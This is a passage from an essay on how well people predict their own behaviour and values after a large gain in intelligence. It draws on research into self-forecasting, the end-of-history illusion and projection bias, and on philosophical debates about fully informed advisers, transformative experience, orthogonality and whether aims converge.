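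The shoppers had already made a start by buying the paint. The researchers also telephoned residents of Waterloo Region in Ontario and asked each to name something they hoped to do within three months but had not yet begun. On average, the 266 people who completed the study gave themselves a 67 per cent chance of doing it, but 31 per cent did. They were just as hopeful about household chores as about weekends away, which suggests that the bias is not confined to acts that make people look generous. People over 40 were no more accurate than younger people, overestimating by 38 points compared with 33. The overestimate grew by about 3.5 percentage points with each extra point on a ten-point scale of intention.

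Poon and colleagues had some participants rate the likely obstacles and competing demands before making their forecasts, but this did not reliably make the forecasts more realistic. In a third study, 266 students predicted whether they would give blood within about eight months. Those who first read a detailed list of things that might help or hinder them agreed more strongly that something might prevent them, but they gave just as much weight to their intentions as the other students did.

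Poon and colleagues suggest that people allow for the obstacles they recognise as applying to them. Adding people's ratings of obstacles to their forecasts did not improve a statistical prediction of who would finish. This seems to conflict with the puzzle study, in which people ignored their circumstances altogether, but few students would think of other people's company as an obstacle to picking up puzzle pieces. Many obstacles to painting a room also become apparent only once the work has started. People go wrong by trusting an intention as though there were no unforeseen obstacles. They can correct for this, without knowing what the obstacles will be, by noticing how often similar plans fail.

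The explanation fits everyday claims about greater intelligence well. A person who says "If I were smarter, I would cure diseases" imagines removing one obstacle, a lack of intelligence, and bases the rest of the forecast on how strongly they now want diseases cured. But a lack of intelligence was not the main reason the people in Ontario failed to clean the garage. A large gain in intelligence would probably remove some of the usual obstacles, such as forgetting, since the definition used here includes memory. A person with that gain might not need the reminder that brought people back to the web survey. They would still have a family, other work and limited time, and they would be no more determined than before unless the gain also changed their character.

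### What people do know about themselves

Self-predictions still have some value. In New Jersey, 46 per cent of those who said they would vote did so, compared with 29 per cent of those who said they would not. In all three elections, combining people's forecasts with their voting records predicted turnout somewhat better than the records alone. In both of Poon and colleagues' follow-up studies, forecasts tracked what people did more closely than stated intentions did, so the forecasts contained information that the intentions did not.

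People also know some things about themselves that others cannot easily see. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire presents a model that predicts people judge their own anxiety, optimism and self-esteem better than others do, because these are largely internal. It also predicts that others who know them well are better judges of how funny or assertive they are, because they see the behaviour from outside.

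This gives more support to people's predictions of what they would aim for if they were far more intelligent than to their predictions of what they would do, but only if their aims stay the same. Someone who says that illness distresses them is probably right, and no friend is better placed to know. But they are describing a feeling they have today. They can't introspect on the feelings they would have after becoming more intelligent, and ordinary adults' values change over the years even without a gain in intelligence.

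The bias also varies between cultures. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, studied situations in which people could share a reward, give money or avoid being rude. People from individualist cultures, which stress personal choice, overestimated how well they would behave. People from collectivist cultures, which stress social roles and obligations, were generally more accurate about themselves. Both groups were roughly accurate about their peers.

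Dunning describes a comparison in which children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children if asked. A week later, when the researchers asked them to give sweets, children from countries such as Britain gave many fewer than they had predicted, while children from countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted. So people do not always overestimate how well they will behave, and those who expect social pressure to affect them may avoid much of this error. The studies do not show whether such people would also be more accurate about the effects of a change in their own minds.

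### Asking what other people did

Since people predict their peers better than themselves, Dunning advises anyone making an important forecast to ask what other people would do in the same situation. If records exist, it is better still to look up what others did. A student who wants to know whether she will buy a daffodil should start from the 43 per cent who bought one last year, then adjust if she has good reason to think she is different. The main advantage of using earlier students as her reference class is that their results already reflect obstacles nobody foresaw, such as rain, an overdue essay or a lack of money.

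Thinking about a group rather than one typical member helps people predict behaviour. In *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness*, Critcher and Dunning (2013) asked 91 Yale undergraduates to judge how honest American students had been in their academic work over the previous month. Those asked what percentage of students had been honest guessed 48 per cent on average. Those asked about one randomly chosen student, identified only as LB, gave that student a 62 per cent chance of having been honest, although the two questions should have the same answer. From later experiments, Critcher and Dunning concluded that people think about conscience when they picture an individual and about social pressure when they picture a crowd. People imagining their enhanced selves are picturing an individual they favour, so they may also think about conscience rather than social pressure.

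People still think they are exceptions even when they have an excellent record of their past results. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the psychologist Christopher Chabris and his colleagues surveyed 3,088 tournament chess players, who all had public ratings based on their results. About 60 per cent said their rating was lower than they deserved. Players with average ratings expected to win six out of ten games against someone with the same rating, although equal ratings imply an even contest.

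Asking people about others fails when popular beliefs about others are wrong. *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (2019) reports an experiment in which people divided a sum of money between themselves and someone else. Those who had not yet had lunch shared €2.60 on average, and those who had eaten shared €2.67. A separate group, told only the second figure, guessed that the hungry people had shared €1.96. Most of this group also believed that hunger would make them more selfish. They took the circumstances into account but were wrong about both themselves and others.

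Most people have seen their friends hungry and still misjudged what hunger does. The risk of misjudging the effects of greater intelligence is higher, because nobody has seen a friend gain 50 IQ points. Someone who asks what other people would do if they became far more intelligent has only novels, films and reputations to go on. They may answer that such people become cold, or wise, or lose interest in money, and this will feel like knowledge about human nature even though no observation supports it.

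Dunning's alternative is to have another person who knows a little about us make the prediction. That could remove some of the self-flattery. An old friend might point out that we have announced four career changes and made none of them. But the friend has never seen the more intelligent version of us either. If we replied that greater intelligence would change this very habit, the friend would have no evidence to settle the matter.

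Part of a claim such as "I would leave my job within a year of becoming smarter" has a reference class, because the speaker is describing a plan they have not begun. Students in the Ontario study carried out only 31 per cent of such plans within three months. That rate is a better starting point than the speaker's certainty, though leaving a job differs in many ways from redecorating a bedroom. It reflects the ordinary ways in which intentions fail, but not the effects of greater intelligence, because nobody in the study had become more intelligent.

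There is no starting figure for that part, and the student studies cannot supply one. They show that people tend to make flattering predictions about themselves even for the next month, but not whether a large gain in intelligence would make the error larger or smaller. If the enhanced self planned better, it might carry out more of what the person now intends, which would make the prediction more accurate. But it would also face circumstances the person has never been in, such as job offers, requests for help and other people's new expectations. The students who predicted that they would pick up the puzzle pieces did not foresee how two silent bystanders would affect them, even though they could easily imagine the situation.

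## Adults predicting how they will change in ten years

The students who misjudged whether they would vote or buy a daffodil were predicting how they would act while still much the same people. Becoming far more intelligent would change a person, and might change their aims too. Nobody has been through a large gain in intelligence, but every adult goes through a milder change over ten years as their habits, tastes and opinions shift. If people predict even that change badly, they have less reason to trust a claim about what they would still want after a much stranger one.

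### Looking ahead at 30 and back at 40

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reported six studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They recruited nearly all the participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about four-fifths were women.

In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to fill it in again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years.

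The researchers compared people's forecasts with the recollections of people ten years older, rather than following the same people for ten years. A 30-year-old looking ahead and a 40-year-old looking back both describe the years from 30 to 40. If their thirties are much alike but the younger person expects less change than the older one remembers, one of them is probably wrong. The researchers made this comparison for every ten-year span between 18 and 68, and on average the forecasts showed less change than the recollections. They called this the end-of-history illusion because people seemed to think their own development had just finished.

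The researchers found the same gap for values and preferences. In one study, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, such as success and security. In another, 7,130 people named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and said whether each had been the same ten years earlier or would be the same ten years later. In both studies the gap was smaller among older people but still present in those over 50. The gap was much wider for values than for personality or preferences on the researchers' standardised scale, and values are the closest of the three to what this report calls aims.

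The last study was designed to measure the mistake in money. Some of its 170 participants said how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week. The first group offered $129 on average and the second $80, so people seemed willing to overpay by 61 per cent for a future chance to enjoy something they like now.

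The researchers suggested two causes. Most people think well of their own character and values, so they may dislike the idea of losing them. It is also hard to imagine having different values, and people may mistake that difficulty for a sign that their values are unlikely to change.

### Is it the forecast or the memory that is wrong?

The 40-year-olds are recalling how much they changed, and they may exaggerate how different they were at 30. If they do, the gap between the change they recall and the change 30-year-olds predict would appear even if the predictions were accurate.

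To check whether people remember their past personalities accurately, Quoidbach and colleagues used data from Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two MIDUS surveys was 0.52, on a measure that equals 1 if everyone gives the same answers both times. In the researchers' own study, agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of past change but to predict too little future change.

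The check against MIDUS is weaker than it looks. MIDUS used a different questionnaire, and people's answers to any questionnaire vary a little from day to day for no lasting reason. This variation lowers the agreement between surveys taken years apart, but it affects the forecasts much less because each forecaster gave both sets of answers in one sitting. If people who repeated the MIDUS questionnaire after a week showed an agreement of 0.80, their real stability over the decade would be about 0.52 divided by 0.80, or 0.65, which is what the forecasters expected. That would mean the forecasts were right and the memories were wrong. The figure of 0.80 is an assumption, but not an outlandish one.

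Another problem, which Jarrett (2013) describes in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, is that a woman may be sure her personality will change without knowing which way. If she thinks she is as likely to become more outgoing as less, her best single forecast is that she will stay as she is, and the researchers would count her as expecting no change. They partly addressed this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". The gap between reported and predicted change remained, but they ran no such check for values.

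A similar problem affects the study of preferences. Someone who gives each of five favourites a 40 per cent chance of changing should answer "the same" five times, even though two of the five will change on average. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers then reduced to "same" or "different". The gap was only about a third as large on the original scale, according to their supplement. Part of the illusion about preferences may come from reducing uncertain answers to two categories.

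Jarrett also doubts that the two concerts are comparable, because people judging an old favourite know whether its later albums were good and may have seen it several times already. Nobody in the study actually paid anything.

### The dispute over life satisfaction

A better test would record people's forecasts and then measure the same people years later. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, did this with 2,390 adults from three rounds of MIDUS, held about nine years apart. In every round, people rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). They treated the second round as the present and compared how people then rated their past and expected future lives with the ratings the same people gave in the first and third rounds.

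| | Average rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| First round | 7.91 |
| First round, as remembered in the second | 7.45 |
| Second round | 7.98 |
| Third round, as expected in the second | 8.20 |
| Third round | 7.94 |

People remembered their earlier lives as worse than they had said at the time, so memory did exaggerate change, at least for life satisfaction. Overall, they also expected an improvement that did not come. Younger and middle-aged people expected too much improvement, and older people too much decline. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people were either accurate or expected too much change, whereas the illusion is expecting too little.

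Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, who wrote the original paper, replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020) that average satisfaction can stay level while individuals' satisfaction rises and falls. They compared the participants to the elevators in a skyscraper, whose average height hardly varies although each one is constantly moving.

Suppose three people each expect their rating to rise by one point. Two rise by two points and the third falls by four. The average change is zero, so as a group they expected too much, even though each person changed by more than the one point they expected. When Quoidbach and colleagues measured the size of each person's change and ignored its direction, they found that people, mainly those between their early 40s and early 70s, had expected too little change.

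Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, answered that the direction of change matters. They repeated the analysis on their own sample, ignoring direction, and got the same result: people expected to change by an average of 0.82 points and actually changed by 0.97. When they took direction into account, people had again expected too much improvement. Of the whole sample, 38 per cent predicted the size of their change correctly, 26 per cent expected too much change and 36 per cent too little.

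Both sides are right, but about different questions. Most people did not underestimate how much they would change, but 58 per cent of those who misjudged the amount did. The average shortfall is about 0.15 of a point on an eleven-point scale, and some of that may again be day-to-day variation, since one bad week can lower a rating. Life satisfaction is also a poor measure of values, because a divorce can lower it a great deal without changing what the person wants from life.

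People expect to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remember changing. This gap is well established. It probably arises partly because people underestimate how much they will change, though that is less certain. The evidence for this is weakest for values, where the gap was widest, because none of these studies recorded people's forecasts of their values and then measured those values ten years later.

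### Projection bias

The economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, describe a related error more exactly. They argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far, so that their forecasts stay too close to their present tastes. In the simplest version of their model:

predicted future taste = (1 − a) × true future taste + a × present taste

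The number a ranges from 0, where the person predicts their future tastes perfectly, to 1, where they expect their tastes not to change at all.

Suppose a man rates his enjoyment of coffee at 2 out of 10, and after a year of drinking it daily he would rate it at 8. If a, the weight his prediction gives to his current taste, is 0.4, he predicts 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6. He is right that he will come to like coffee more, but his forecast is 2.4 points too low. This error is a times the six-point change in his rating, so for a given value of a, a bigger change in taste produces a bigger error.

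An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues discuss, gives a rough idea of how large a can be. Office workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some chose when they were hungry and some just after lunch, and some expected the snack at a hungry time of day and some just after lunch. When people were hungry and expected to be hungry, 78 per cent chose an unhealthy snack. When they were full and expected to be full, 26 per cent did. Of those who were full but expected to be hungry, 56 per cent chose one, so they allowed for 30 of the 52 points by which hunger changes people's choices. That corresponds to a value of about 0.42. For hungry people who expected to be full, the figure was 42 per cent, and a is about 0.31. (The formula describes how much people enjoy things, so applying it to percentages is only a rough guide.)

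These office workers had been hungry thousands of times. Experience of a change evidently does not stop people from underestimating it.

People can overestimate how much a major change will affect their lives. In one study, healthy people guessed that life on long-term kidney dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues think much of this difference arises because healthy people judge dialysis by their present tastes and underestimate how far patients adapt. Someone who imagines being far more intelligent could make the same mistake by expecting the thrill, or boredom with other people, to last when it might fade.

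The model also bears on the prediction that one would stop caring about money if one were more intelligent. People who earn more get used to spending more. Loewenstein and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a person with projection bias will then value extra income more than they had planned to. Someone whose greater intelligence brought a higher salary might therefore come to care about money more than they expected, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Loewenstein and colleagues are wary of applying this result beyond their simple model.

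### From ten years older to far more intelligent

Ageing is slow, and people predicting how it will change them draw on having watched it happen to others. Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, asked 70 students to rate themselves and people in general at nine stages of life. The students expected to age much as they thought others did, but to change less. On a scale from 0 to 6, they expected other people's openness to new experience to fall from 4.46 in their late twenties to 1.91 after 70, and their own to fall from 4.64 to 3.34.

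In a separate study by the same researchers, students expected to become clearly calmer and more self-disciplined over the next ten years, although other students reported almost no such change over the previous ten. So people can predict considerable change in themselves when they share a belief about how people change with age, especially a flattering one.

People can watch others age and still misjudge how much personality changes. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 American adults how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants rated personality traits among the most stable. The researchers then analysed long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries and found that average personality changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction, and sometimes more.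 The participants were judging people in general, so reluctance to imagine losing their own good qualities can't fully explain their error.

People who imagine being far more intelligent lack even this kind of experience, so their forecasts probably rely still more on what they want now.

People who say "I would stop caring about status" if they were far more intelligent may already think that status isn't worth caring about. If so, they are predicting that the enhanced self would live up to values they hold today, even though the claim seems to predict a large change. A forecast that allowed for a change in values would have to include the chance that the enhanced self would come to think status important, or would lose interest in curing diseases.

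There are also reasons to expect a smaller error. People can easily overlook a slow change, but someone asked to imagine gaining 50 IQ points knows to expect a large one and might overestimate it. The office workers made the error even though they were familiar with hunger, so being unfamiliar with greater intelligence may add less to the error than it seems. Greater intelligence might also leave a person's values unchanged. In the formula, the true future taste would then equal the present taste, and the error would be zero for any value of a.

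People probably underestimate how much a large gain in intelligence would change what they want, and by more than they underestimate the effects of ten years. This inference is weak because it extends disputed and mostly modest effects to a change that no study has observed. The formula may not apply, because it assumes that people know which way their tastes will move. Loewenstein and colleagues give noise as a possible exception, since people expect to get used to it but tend to find it more irritating over time. Nobody knows which way greater intelligence would move a person's values, and the person might come to care about things they could not have imagined beforehand.

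## Imagining a fully informed version of oneself

Nobody knows how greater intelligence would change a person's values, but philosophers have long used an imagined self who knows more and reasons better as a standard for what people should want. In an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author trace the idea back to at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered it. Most of these philosophers were trying to explain what is good for a person, not predict how anyone would behave. But their standard depends on what a far more capable version of someone would want, and critics have asked for decades whether there is a fact about that and whether anyone could know it.

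### Railton's adviser

People often want things only because they are missing a fact. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty man who wants to drink from a glass until he learns that it contains poison. His later desire seems better than his earlier one, apparently because of the new information.

The simplest theory built on such cases is that something is good for a person if they would want it after learning everything relevant. This gives odd results. A woman who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look it up. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's wish to tackle a hard problem is poor evidence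 of what would be good for the labourer.

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this difficulty by making the informed self an adviser. On his account, which Shemmer quotes, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue". The first "he" is the informed self, who considers the person's present situation with full and vivid knowledge and makes no errors of reasoning. The woman's adviser would want her to look up the time, even though it doesn't need to itself.

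The same distinction applies to everyday claims. Someone who says "If I were far more intelligent, I would leave my job and do research" is predicting what the enhanced self would do in its own position. The enhanced self might advise the speaker to keep the job, because the speaker can't yet do the research. So even if people correctly predicted how their enhanced selves would live, they couldn't infer from that how to live now.

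Shemmer explains that Railton's adviser must be able to understand all the information, and critics have argued that it must also have experienced the lives open to the person. Idealising a person in this way therefore makes them much more intelligent and changes them in many other ways.

Railton's definition requires a definite fact about what this adviser would want. The definition can be true even if nobody knows that fact, but anyone who wants to act on the advice, or to predict the enhanced self, needs some access to it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes a common complaint that it would be impossible to know much about what a highly idealised agent would want. He uses this complaint to defend such theories against the charge that philosophers rig them to give the answers they already favour. He argues that anyone rigging a theory would choose an adviser whose answers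 were easier to find out.

People seem to find it very easy to describe their enhanced selves. They say at once that they would stop caring about status. If Sobel is right about how little anyone can know here, they are probably imagining someone much closer to their present selves, as we would also expect from projection bias.

### From a glass of poison to an ideal observer

We don't need to imagine an adviser to see that the thirsty man should put the glass down. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how philosophers move from such easy cases to imagining an almost godlike adviser.

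Cathy does not want a cat, but only because she falsely believes she is allergic to them. Correcting that belief is enough to fix her mistake. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, so he needs new information. Someone who has heard that opera is wonderful may still not want to go until they have tried it, so they need experience as well as information, and some tastes also take training. A man who is too impatient to enjoy being a parent might find it deeply rewarding if he were more patient, so it seems that even his character needs correcting.

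The fully informed adviser ends up having to consider every option from the point of view of every kind of person the advisee might become, and to decide which of those people to trust. Noggle points out that he might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual and a business degree if he became more worldly. To say which change would be an improvement, we would already have to know what makes a life go well, which is what the adviser was supposed to tell us.

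Self-predictions vary in the same way. "If I knew that was poison, I would put it down" is a very safe prediction, because only one belief changes and the speaker still wants a safe drink. "If I understood everything, I would stop caring about money" changes nearly everything about the speaker, so there is nothing fixed to base the prediction on.

### One adviser and many lives

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that the whole approach is unworkable because some lives can only be judged by someone who has lived them, and living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has spent 30 years as a concert pianist cannot then find out what it is like to be content without ever having heard a piano played well.

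An adviser who lived all the possible lives in a row, remembering each one, would therefore get most of them wrong. Sobel thinks the most plausible alternative is for the adviser to forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. According to crazy88 and the co-author, he doubts that this would work either. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like having lived it. It might also drive the adviser mad. The adviser might even decide, having known far better lives, that its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead, much as someone might judge their own life harshly after a severe brain injury.

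Another objection is that the adviser's outlook would change as it learned, so it might recommend one life at first and a different one later. Any rule for choosing between the two would need its own defence.

Connie Rosati reaches a similar conclusion. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness. A normal person can fully appreciate each life only by already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change its character so completely that it would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible.

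The best reply to Sobel is to require less of the adviser. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that Sobel's argument fails if the adviser is allowed to make some mistakes, since it can then also work with incomplete information. One commenter gave an example in which anyone can tell which of two lives is better without living either: Alice spends her only day alive reading a good book, and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Another commenter replied, correctly, that settling an easy case doesn't show that every case can be settled. But people who want practical advice or a rough forecast don't need every case settled.

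Crazy88 and a co-author propose replacing the single adviser with a parliament. Many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, would vote and trade with one another. No member would have to forget anything or hold every life in mind, but no member could compare all the lives either. The result would also depend on which versions got a seat. If most of the possible lives drove people mad, choosing members at random might produce a parliament in which most members were mad.

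These replies help with self-prediction only when the question is small. A person deciding whether to take up the piano can ask people who did. But someone predicting how they would live with far greater intelligence is comparing their present life with one they have not lived and cannot yet fully understand, and they have nobody with experience of it to ask.

### Whether the adviser's verdict counts

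Even if a single adviser could take everything in and reach a clear verdict, Rosati (1995) argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that the original person might have no reason to care. People need the right emotions to grasp some kinds of information. To understand how much a woman hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults, her adviser must feel for those friends. If the woman herself has little empathy, she may be unmoved by what her empathetic adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order the chocolate pie.

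Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), makes the related point that people are able to value things as they do largely because of the limits that the theory removes. People enjoy a detective story partly because they don't know who did it, and they treasure old friends partly because they have time for only a few. It is hard to say what would be left of these values in someone without those limits.

Among defenders, Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's premise that something can be good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counters her by counting people's ideals, such as wanting to be a more patient parent, as part of what already motivates them. An adviser who acted on those ideals would be less of a stranger. Rosati is unsure how much her objection proves, and she allows that the adviser could have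 authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person seek a better view.

Others would idealise the person only in part. Norlin suggests that the adviser should know everything the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. Noggle would correct people's mistakes but keep the central concerns that make them who they are. Shemmer suggests that the adviser should give only advice that could be justified to somebody the person has good reason to trust, even if the person could not follow the justification.

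Partial idealisation also helps the forecaster, because a person can say more about an adviser who has changed less. This limit on change is also a weakness here, because a person who gains 50 IQ points and then spends 20 years learning might not keep their central concerns. Noggle's theory is meant to identify the version of a person who deserves to be heard, not to predict who that person would become.

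A large change could also happen gradually, with each version of the person approving the next in advance and no version differing much from the one before. But the small risks would add up. If each of 50 steps had an independent 2 per cent chance of introducing a change that the original person would reject, the chance of avoiding all such changes would be about 36 per cent (0.98^50). Later versions might not notice these changes, since they would judge them by values that had already shifted. The original person would also still have to predict the result of all 50 steps, even though predicting the next one might be quite easy.

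The philosopher Derek Baker adds a different worry, that a deliberator who knew everything would already know what it was going to choose.

### Becoming a vampire

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul asks how people can choose rationally when they cannot know what they are choosing. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. The change is painless but permanent. All your friends have accepted, and they tell you they love their new lives and would never go back. They also say they can't explain it to a human and that you will have to find out for yourself.

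The usual way to make a choice is to imagine each outcome, judge how good it would be and weigh that by how likely it is. Paul argues that this method fails here for two separate reasons.

- Nobody can know what it is like to be a vampire until they have become one, so a human cannot assign the outcome a value. Paul calls such experiences epistemically transformative. Tasting a durian for the first time is a minor example.
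- Becoming a vampire also changes what a person cares about most. Paul calls this personally transformative. A human who finds the idea of drinking blood revolting may love it afterwards, so it is unclear whether the human's preferences or the vampire's should decide the matter.

In Paul's view, having a first child is a real choice with both features. She suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, rather than whether they would enjoy it.

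Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can use testimony and statistics to estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Suppose that 100 people much like you have become vampires, and that 90 of them rate their lives at 9 out of 10 while the other 10 rate theirs at 2. The average is 8.3. If you rate your present life at 6, you have a sensible case for becoming a vampire, even though you have no idea what it feels like.

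This seems a good answer to the problem of ignorance. It is a weaker answer to the problem of changed preferences, because the ratings come from vampires using vampire standards. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. Perfect statistics would only confirm that this person will regret either choice. Paul also objects that people who choose their lives based on averages are no longer choosing from their own point of view.

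Predicting what you would do requires less information than making a choice. If 70 of the 100 new vampires left their jobs within a year, 70 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate of your chance of leaving yours. You don't need to know what vampires feel or whose preferences ought to count. As with the students who predicted whether they would buy a daffodil, a record of what similar people did can make up for a poor imagination.

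### Whether greater intelligence is like becoming a vampire

How far a gain in intelligence meets Paul's first condition depends on which abilities improve. People already have some idea of what faster thought would give them, because they can spend longer on a problem, and of what better memory would give them, because their memory works better on some days than others. A gain in the quality of thought is much more like becoming a vampire, since its value would come partly from thoughts the person cannot yet have. Its practical results may be easier to value in advance. For example, someone who cannot imagine understanding a proof can still know that they would like a cure for a disease.

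The second condition is more doubtful. Paul stipulates that becoming a vampire changes people's preferences, but we can't settle by stipulation what greater intelligence would do. People who are tired or ill often think much worse than usual but still love the same people and want roughly the same career, so small temporary changes in ability don't seem to change people's aims much. This is only weak evidence about the effects of a large and permanent gain.

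Growing up is the closest experience every adult has had to becoming far more intelligent. A seven-year-old who promises to eat only sweets as an adult is usually wrong, partly because he cannot foresee what he will understand about teeth and stomachs. But children also change physically, get an education and take on new responsibilities, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in their aims comes from better reasoning.

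The critics may be right that testimony and statistics can replace imagination, but this reply is also much weaker here because the evidence does not exist. Paul's vampires were once human, so they can compare the two lives. Nobody has gone from average intelligence to far greater intelligence as an adult, so there is no testimony or data about that change. People who have always been very intelligent can describe their lives, but not what it is like to become that way.

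### The case that aims persist

If greater intelligence left people's aims alone, forecasting would be much easier. Someone who wants diseases cured would still want that afterwards and would be better at it. The best-known idea on this side is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he developed with machines in mind. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay that argues against it, quotes his statement that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. (A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means.)

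According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent agent could want almost anything. It doesn't follow that a person who became highly intelligent would still want what they want now. That requires a second argument, which Bostrom also makes, that agents tend to protect their final goals because they judge any proposed change by the goals they already have.

Suppose a woman cares most about curing diseases, and somebody offers her a treatment that would double her intellectual ability but leave her interested only in pure mathematics. Judging by her present aims, she refuses or asks for a treatment without the side effect, because fewer diseases would get cured if she accepted. If she became more intelligent by some other means, she would be better at noticing and avoiding such threats to her aims. On this view, greater intelligence makes aims more stable.

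The argument is strong for an agent that knows exactly what it wants and controls how it changes, but few people fit that description. They often don't know what they want most, and they sometimes choose to change their values. A woman who enjoys seeing a rival fail may wish she were kinder. Bostrom himself notes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and that someone may decide to have a child while expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. The adults who answered questionnaires about their values reported changes that most of them had probably not planned. People also need some warning to protect their values, which they would have if offered a pill that would make them care only about mathematics, but not when a new interest grows on them over several years of reading.

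### The case that better understanding corrects aims

Other philosophers think that some aims are mistakes and that a good enough reasoner would give them up. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He knows how much the agony will hurt, and when Tuesday comes he will mind it as much as anyone. The essay argues that if he became far more intelligent, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference.

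The essay then argues more generally that a very capable reasoner would discover evolution and work out difficult mathematics, so if there are also facts about what is worth wanting, it would be strange for the reasoner to miss only those. The argument depends on such facts existing, which the essay considers about 85 per cent likely. After allowing for other objections, it gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50 per cent chance of being true.

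Sobel discusses David Enoch's example of a watch. Repairing a watch can make it more accurate only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Similarly, if some facts about what is worth wanting don't depend on people's aims, better reasoning might bring those aims closer to the facts. If there are no such facts, we need some other reason to expect intelligent people's aims to move in the same direction.

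One of the essay's readers suggests that humans who could imagine more vividly what it is like to be a slave would be less likely to support slavery, even if there are no moral facts to discover. This report's definition of intelligence includes empathy, so a large gain in intelligence might well have this effect. But knowing exactly how other people feel can also help someone exploit them, as it helps a con artist.

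Another reader replies that the man who ignores Tuesdays need not be reasoning badly. His beliefs may be true and his plans consistent, and the problem is what he wants. The reader compares possible sets of beliefs to a huge spider's web with many dense clusters. Reasoning moves people along the threads towards greater consistency, but perhaps only to the nearest cluster, which may not be the right one.

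Even if this reply fails, convergence would help people predict their own aims only if they already knew which aims far more intelligent people converge on. Someone who says "Anyone intelligent enough would stop caring about money" assumes both that aims converge and that they converge on the speaker's opinion.

### The case that aims depend on the route

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people may have no single set of aims that greater intelligence would reveal. He contrasts them with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in one place. Its knowledge and reasoning could improve enormously while that instruction stayed the same. Humans have no separate place for their aims, and because their beliefs, wants and habits of thought are tangled together, improving some may change the others.

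The order of the changes could then matter. Suppose a man meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start medical training in another state. He moves there with her, reads Seneca and makes new friends, and his values shift. If he had met someone else first, he might have read the same books years later and thought little of them. Carlsmith suspects that two versions of a person who had each eventually learned everything could also want different things because they had learned it in a different order.

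He also asks us to imagine a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He can now predict his later aims very accurately, but he can't tell from the prediction whether the novel would open his eyes or brainwash him. After reading it, he would say that it had opened his eyes, but he would probably say the same if he had been brainwashed, so his later approval can't settle the question.

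In his most extreme case, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light that carry out a computation he can't explain to the original Joe. When pressed, he says the computation is a bit like happiness. The original Joe would rather have a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe says this would be a terrible mistake, and the original Joe has no obvious way to tell whether this is wisdom or the view of an alien.

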